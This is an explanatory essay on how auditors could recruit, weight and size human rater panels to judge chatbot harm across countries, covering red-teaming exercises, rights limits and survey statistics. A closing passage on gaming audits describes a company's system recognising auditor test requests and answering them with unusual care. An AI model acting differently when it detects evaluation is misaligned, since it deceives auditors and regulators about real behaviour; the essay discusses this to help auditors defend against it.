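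The 54 were specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, and they helped choose the three kinds of bias that mattered most in their own country. Japan's six came from two universities, a research institute, the country's AI safety institute and an industry association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* recommends consulting people on the guidelines, so that the threshold for "harmful" matches what each society expects. This again combines a common method with local content.

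The trade publication Campaign Asia highlighted the finding that 86.1% of the bias incidents took only one prompt. Experts had set out to provoke these incidents, so the figure shows how little effort they needed, not how often ordinary users would meet such replies. Six specialists per country are well placed to recognise a stereotype but too few to establish what their compatriots would tolerate.

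In the latest round, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leak data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Testing for leaks requires less agreement between the publics of different countries, because whether an application revealed a customer's address is a matter of fact.

Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) links the 2024 exercise to joint testing by national AI safety institutes. When the institutes tested a model judge in ten languages, they used human reviewers to correct its labels. Neither exercise measured the views of a representative sample of any country's public.

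### When the local majority would permit the harm

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to find out whether his neighbour is gay so that he can report the neighbour to the police, and the chatbot helps. In a country where most people support such arrests, 80% of a representative panel might call the reply acceptable. If the auditor relies on the judgments of people in the country where the system is used, the system passes.

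The strictest public would reject this reply. But this same country's public might be the strictest on other questions, and applying its judgment everywhere would then remove frank advice to gay teenagers in every country. A pooled panel would protect the neighbour only if enough of its members came from more tolerant countries.

The panel also answered the wrong question. Its members said the harm was acceptable, which is no evidence that the neighbour would be unharmed. An auditor can establish the likely harm from arrest records or by interviewing people who have lived through it, and then ask whether any majority is entitled to approve that harm.

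Human rights law limits what a majority may approve. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most states have joined, requires them to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. In *Bayev v. Russia* (2017), Russia defended a ban on promoting homosexuality to minors partly by citing public disapproval, but the European Court of Human Rights held that a minority's rights can't depend on the majority's acceptance. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights that goes beyond complying with national law.

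The same law leaves more room for local standards of decency. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights upheld England's seizure of a schoolbook with a chapter on sex, although the book circulated freely in much of Europe. The court reasoned that European countries had no uniform conception of morals. An auditor could follow this division by letting local panels decide how much swearing or nudity is acceptable, but not whether a chatbot may help persecute someone.

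Local additions also need a limit. A majority that can't authorise persecution might still ask a company to block all information about a minority's religion, and call that a local standard of decency. The auditor should apply the conditions in *Graffione* by requiring evidence of a serious harm and asking whether a milder measure, such as a warning, would prevent it. The majority's dislike of the minority wouldn't count as a harm.

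Local law complicates the question of which country's people count. Some everyday requests in *XL-SafetyBench* would break laws on blasphemy or insulting a monarch, and a model passes if its response identifies the problem. Such a warning can keep a user out of prison without endorsing the law. An auditor should score it separately from a refusal to discuss the monarchy at all.

The hardest part is deciding what belongs in the shared minimum, because governments disagree about that too. The United States, for example, joined the Covenant with a reservation that the provision on hatred doesn't require it to restrict free speech. A minimum that covered only an AI system's help with violence, persecution or unlawful detention would attract more agreement than one that also covered every insult.

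The people a standard is meant to protect may be unable to help write it. A gay man in a country where homosexuality is a crime would risk arrest if he joined a panel openly. An auditor could interview exiles instead, but they may judge the danger differently from people who stayed.

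## How an auditor could build a reference population

A hypothetical chatbot has 60% of its users in country A, 30% in country B and 10% in country C. An auditor has to find out whether its output harms people, and can afford 600 raters. The table lists the auditor's decisions in the order they should be made, and shows how far the EU's audit rules for the largest online services settle each one. The European Commission wrote those rules for samples of data and information, so they apply to the choice of raters only by analogy.

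| Step | What the EU rules settle | What they leave to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the legal question | The duty to check | How to turn it into something raters can answer |
| 2. Define the foreseeable audience | Regional and linguistic differences in use are relevant to risk | Which countries, and which people besides users |
| 3. Choose the groups | Minors, vulnerable groups and minorities need attention where appropriate | Which groups, and how finely to divide them |
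| 4. Find a list to sample from | The company must provide all the data the audit needs | Which list |
| 5. Recruit | The company may not interfere with sampling | Method, quotas and pay |
| 6. Word the question | Nothing | Everything |
| 7. Set the number of ratings | The auditor must justify the sample size | The number |
| 8. Analyse | A recital suggests identifying the margin of error | Weights and missing answers |
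| 9. Apply the decision rule | The criteria and threshold must exist before the work starts | Their content |
| 10. Publish | The report must describe the methods and any later changes | How much to disclose about the panel |

The AI Act's data requirements for high-risk systems might add a duty to match raters to the people on whom the system is used, but nobody has established that.

### Who has already specified a panel

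A much more exact rule exists for medicine bottles. The United States requires child-resistant packaging for many medicines and household chemicals, and federal regulations specify who must test it. The text on eCFR, the online edition of those regulations, sets these requirements for reclosable packages:

| | Children | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 50 to 200, in groups of 50 | 100 |
| Age | 30% aged 42–44 months, 40% aged 45–48, 30% aged 49–51 | 25% aged 50–54, 25% aged 55–59, 50% aged 60–70 |
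| Sex | Nearly equal numbers in each age band | 70% women |
| Share from one site | At most 20% of each group | At most 24% |
| Share tested by one person | At most 30% of each group | At most 35% |
| Result needed | 85% can't open it before a demonstration, and 80% can't after one | 90% can open it and close it properly |

The children's test can stop early. A package passes if no more than three of the first 50 children open it within five minutes and no more than five do within ten. It fails if at least 11 open it within five minutes or at least 15 within ten. If the result is in between, the tester adds another 50 children, up to a total of 200. An AI auditor could also save money by stopping early on systems that are clearly safe or clearly harmful.

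The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced a panel of adults aged 18 to 45 with a panel of older adults. Changing the reference population changed the standard, because a cap that suited 30-year-olds could now fail if 65-year-olds struggled with it.

The regulation also excludes people with an obvious disability and doesn't count adults who can't open two ordinary packages. These exclusions make results more consistent, but they leave out people with severe arthritis, who are among the least able to open the cap.

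Official documents on AI are less specific about who should make the judgments. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a Chinese national standard in force since November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. It also requires companies to train and test the people who label training data, and it bars anyone from both labelling and reviewing data in the same task. Its requirements for labellers cover knowledge and skills, not age, region or background, so they describe trained assessors rather than a sample of the public.

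The US National Institute of Standards and Technology comes closer in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which says evaluations with human subjects should be "representative of the relevant population" (*MEASURE-2.2*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools). That is the right principle, but an auditor still has to work out which population is relevant.

### From a legal duty to a list of people

The auditor first has to decide what the raters' answers are evidence of. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes panels whose preferences are the standard from panels used to estimate a correct answer that nobody can observe directly. Auditing the chatbot's reply about a disability benefit requires both. There is a correct answer to whether the reply misstates the eligibility rules, so the auditor can test raters on cases with known answers and drop those who do badly. Whether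 the joke about fake claimants is acceptable depends on the population's standards, so dropping raters because they disagree with the others would change the standard.

The auditor can then define the audience. They can start by counting users if they want to know how many people the system harms, or conversations if they want to know how often harmful replies occur. These can differ, since country C might have 10% of the users but 25% of the conversations. Teenagers who use the chatbot despite an age limit in the company's terms are still part of the foreseeable audience. The audience may also include people who never use the chatbot, such as those it jokes about.

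This definition determines how to weight the panel later. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weighted a survey to match the population of AI users. AI use rises steeply with education and falls with age, so matching the survey to all adults would have made the sample look more like non-users. All adults would be the right target for a question about what the national public accepts.

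The auditor should then publish the list of groups before any rating starts. The budget limits how many groups can have separate results. With 600 raters, six groups of 100 would each have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and twelve groups of 50 would each have one of about 14. Within each country, it makes sense to follow the geo-cultural study's advice and recruit by cultural background as well as demographics.

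The auditor next needs a *sampling frame*, the list from which to draw people. For users, the best one is the company's list of accounts, including recently inactive ones. For the public, a population register or address file is better. Complete lists of exposed groups seldom exist, so the auditor can screen a large general sample for their members and use charities to reach those the sample misses, recording which source each person came from.

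EU-designated companies must give auditors access to all necessary data, including personal data, but it is less clear that this lets an auditor contact users. A practical alternative is for the chatbot to show an invitation to users chosen with random numbers that the auditor supplies.

### Six hundred raters in three countries

If *n* randomly chosen people answer a yes-or-no question and a share *p* say yes, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

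1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The margin of error is largest when the proportion *p* is 50%. Recruiting 600 raters in proportion to users puts 360 in country A, 180 in B and 60 in C. With only 60 raters, a 50% result in C has a margin of about 12.7 points. Recruiting 200 in each country cuts C's margin to about 6.9 points.

The second panel gives C too much influence on the overall result, so the auditor has to weight the ratings to match each country's share of users. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* weights each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. Each country supplies a third of the raters, so a rater in A gets a weight of 0.6 ÷ ⅓ = 1.8, a rater in B gets 0.9 and a rater in C gets 0.3.

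Unequal weights cost precision. The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the loss as an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

*n*ₑ = (Σ*wᵢ*)² / Σ*wᵢ*²,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of rater *i*. Here that is

600² / (200 × 1.8² + 200 × 0.9² + 200 × 0.3²) ≈ 435.

The formula assumes that opinions vary about equally in each country. The table adds a compromise between the two plans:

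| Raters in A, B and C | Margin in A | Margin in B | Margin in C | Effective sample overall | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 180, 60 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 600 | 4.0 |
| 300, 180, 120 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 561 | 4.1 |
| 200, 200, 200 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 435 | 4.7 |

Equal recruitment nearly halves the margin of error in C and adds only 0.7 points to the overall one. If 42% of C's raters object and the system fails at 50%, 60 raters give a range of about 30% to 55%, which is too wide to show whether the system passes. With 200, the range is about 35% to 49%, and the system passes. Equal recruitment is therefore better if each country gets its own verdict, while proportional recruitment is better if only the overall figure counts.

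Forgetting the weights would turn a pass into a fail in the earlier example of three countries. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) applies the same weighting principle to test items. Sampling some kinds of item more heavily doesn't bias the result as long as each kind's weight reflects its share of the whole.

Weighting can't make up for having very few raters from a group. If people over 70 are 10% of C's users but only two of its 200 raters, each of the two gets a weight of 10 within that country's panel. The effective sample drops from 200 to 110, and two people represent a tenth of the users. The auditor should recruit more raters over 70.

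### The people who don't answer

The margin of error covers the luck of the draw, but not the difference between people who take part and people who don't. If a share *r* of those invited respond, the resulting error is

(1 − *r*) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average).

Suppose the auditor invites 2,000 people in C and 200 respond, of whom 40% object to the joke. If only 25% of the 1,800 non-respondents would object, the figure for all 2,000 is 26.5%. That 13.5-point gap is about twice the margin of error, and inviting 20,000 people wouldn't narrow it. The auditor would do better to spend the money on telephoning 100 randomly chosen non-respondents, offering them more pay and comparing their answers with the respondents'.

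Quotas and weights help when they cover the factors that make people answer differently. A Swiss survey, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), set quotas for age, gender and language region, and also weighted its sample for education and political orientation.

Annotators' attitudes to AI may also affect their judgments. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI system had suggested. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, because they let fewer of its mistakes through. More than half of the annotators skipped the survey about their attitudes, and this group performed much like those who liked AI more. An auditor should therefore ask about attitudes before accepting anyone onto the panel. Weighting the panel by attitude is harder, because censuses don't record how people feel about AI.

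Commercial online panels are quick and cheap, but their members volunteered to take surveys, so the margin-of-error formula is only a rough guide. Panel members may also be more comfortable with technology than the average user, and some may paste the questions into a chatbot. Attention checks can catch careless raters, but a confusing check, like the one in the Princeton survey about Twitter's badges, would exclude careful people too.

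A company might offer simulated raters instead. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared survey respondents with language models that played people with the same characteristics. Those characteristics predicted 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, but 70% of the variation in a Gemini model's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Simulated disabled women from C would probably agree with each other far more than real ones do, and an auditor would mistake the model's stereotype of them for real agreement.

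### One question in three languages

Because scores depend on whose harm raters have in mind, the question should name the people concerned. For the joke about fake claimants, an auditor could ask three separate questions:

- How much would this reply upset you if you received it?
- How much would it upset someone who claims this benefit?
- Is it acceptable for a chatbot to add this joke to advice about benefits?

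The second question gets everyone to think of the same people. If non-claimants' predictions fall well below claimants' own answers, the auditor has evidence that the majority underestimates the harm.

The US packaging rule specifies the wording of the test as well as the panel. Testers must hand over the package and say, "Please try to open this for me." An auditor should be as strict, and keep the question wording, question order and answer scale the same every year. Before the first survey, a dozen people in each country should read the draft questions and explain each one in their own words.

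Raters in C should see what the chatbot originally writes in C's language, because a translation can soften an insult or introduce one. The questions raters answer do need translating. The word for "offensive" may be stronger in one language than in another, so two translators can work separately and then compare versions.

A better check is to recruit people who speak both languages and randomly assign half to each version. If one version produces clearly higher scores for the same outputs, some of the gap between the countries comes from the wording. With 100 people per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so this check would detect only a large wording effect.

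### Children, disabled raters and distress

In the packaging test, a parent signs a consent form, the child works in a familiar place, and the tester may not offer a reward or describe the test as a game. These safeguards are enough because an empty bottle is harmless. An auditor could show children an innocuous deepfake and ask whether it is real. But it would be wrong to show a 13-year-old advice on self-harm to find out how harmful it is. To judge such advice, the auditor needs clinicians, parents and records of what has happened to young users. Older teenagers can discuss a description of the advice.

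Disabled people should be on the panel whenever they are part of the foreseeable audience, as they always are for a general chatbot. The auditor should provide materials that work with screen readers, plain-language versions, and as much time as raters need. A supporter may read the questions aloud, but the rater must choose the answers. The auditor should also check whether payment would reduce a rater's benefits, since people may otherwise decline to take part for a reason unrelated to the chatbot.

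Besides short sessions, all raters need a warning about the content, the right to stop without losing pay, and someone to talk to afterwards. Letting them skip outputs complicates the analysis, because the raters who skip the worst outputs may be the ones most hurt by them. If 10% of raters skip an output and the rest give it an average of 1.4, it passes a limit of 1.5. Counting each skip as a 4 raises the average to 1.66, and the output fails. The auditor should publish the verdict both ways, because the true average probably lies between the two.

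### More outputs or more raters?

One person's ratings resemble each other, because some people are stricter than others. So 600 people who rate 50 outputs each don't provide 30,000 independent judgments. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of outputs each person rates and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from individual strictness. In DIVE, the dataset of ratings of AI images, ρ was about 0.21.

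| Outputs per rater | Total ratings | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1.00 | 600 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 2.89 | 2,076 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 4.99 | 2,405 |
| 50 | 30,000 | 11.29 | 2,657 |

Having each rater judge 50 outputs instead of 10 takes five times the work but adds only 28% to the equivalent number of independent ratings. With 600 raters, that number can't exceed about 2,860, however many outputs they rate. After each rater has judged 10 or 20 outputs, the money is better spent on new raters.

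Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that researchers can underestimate how many ratings they need if they ignore which ratings came from the same people. They repeatedly resampled real ratings to find how many it takes to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. In one dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the researchers kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures and at least doubled on the others.

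An auditor also has to decide how many people should rate each output. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 raters per item. On every dataset, at least one measure could separate two models with 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than 10 raters per item. The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on the measure. For online comments, checking for a match with the majority's label took at least 2,500 ratings, one for each of 2,500 comments. To compare the full spread of opinion, 1,000 ratings were enough, with 120 people rating each comment.

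*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) advises adding items to study majority verdicts and adding raters to study the range of opinion. An auditor shouldn't follow the advice about raters too literally. At 120 raters per comment, 1,000 ratings cover about eight comments. Eight comments can be enough to distinguish two simulated models whose errors are spread evenly, but eight outputs can't represent everything a chatbot writes about health, religion and money.

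Other studies seem to conflict on how many ratings to collect per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for the same budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating every document once gave more stable results than rating half of them twice. But the second study had only three ratings per item to draw on, so it couldn't test whether ten or a hundred would help.

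A pilot can provide a number for a particular audit. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, uses a standard formula for the number of raters *k* that gives their average score a reliability of at least 0.75:

*k* = 3(1 − *r*)/*r*, rounded up,

where *r* is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same item. In DIVE, differences between images and topics made up about 22% of the variation, so *r* is about 0.22 and *k* is 11. To judge individual outputs country by country, the auditor needs 11 raters in each country. If the 200 raters in C rate 20 outputs each, they can cover about 360 outputs.

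### What it would cost

If each of the 600 raters judged 20 outputs, they would produce 12,000 ratings. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, assumes a cautious 25 judgments an hour. At that rate the work would take 480 hours, and at €15 an hour the raters' pay would be €7,200. Finding people in C, translating the questions and providing support could easily cost more than that, but the total would still be small for a company with millions of users.

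*Qistas* sets its budget before finalising the test and lists possible cuts in advance, sparing the samples on sensitive subjects. The chatbot's auditor should do the same. The auditor could reasonably start by cutting mild jokes from the test, but cutting country C would remove the people whose verdict is hardest to guess.

### How a company could game the panel

The easiest way for a company to skew the result is to control who takes part. It could invite only paying subscribers, or define its audience as adults in A and B. It could also run several panels and submit the best result. If a system is exactly on the pass line, it has a 50% chance of passing with one panel, but an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of passing with at least one of three independent panels. Registering every panel with the regulator before recruitment would stop companies from reporting only the best one.

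The EU's ban on interference should prevent the company from choosing the sample, but it gives less protection against a company that changes what the raters see. The company could recognise the auditor's test requests and answer them with unusual care, which is much harder if the auditor draws outputs from real conversations, with users' details removed. It could also train its next model to avoid the exact phrases that last year's raters disliked, which is less useful if the auditor collects fresh outputs each year.

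Outsiders can manipulate a panel too. A campaign group could urge its members to join and give every output a 4. An auditor can limit this manipulation by inviting people at random instead of accepting volunteers, and by asking them what effect the output would have.

### Deciding and publishing

The auditor should use each person, rather than each rating, as the unit of analysis, with a model that accounts for how strict each rater is. The auditor then applies the aggregation rule fixed at the start, which must also cover results too uncertain to place above or below the limit. For example, if 47% of C's 200 raters object, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 54%, so the true share could be on either side of a 50% limit.

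The auditor could then recruit another group, as the packaging testers do, up to a maximum set in advance. Checking the result repeatedly makes a pass by chance more likely, so the early thresholds have to be stricter. A regulator should decide in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt if the result is still unclear at the maximum, perhaps the company for crude jokes and the public for advice on self-harm.

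The report should then let readers judge the panel. For each country and group, it should give the number of people invited, the number who took part, and how many the auditor excluded and why. It should also include the weights, the effective sample size, the exact questions in every language, the pay, the share of outputs skipped, and every change to the plan.

Some of these details could identify people. If C's panel includes a group of three deaf raters from a small town, publishing their ages and answers might reveal who they are. The auditor can publish their figures combined with a neighbouring region's and give the regulator the full table. In a country that punishes homosexuality, even the regulator shouldn't receive the names of gay raters, and the auditor should avoid recording them.
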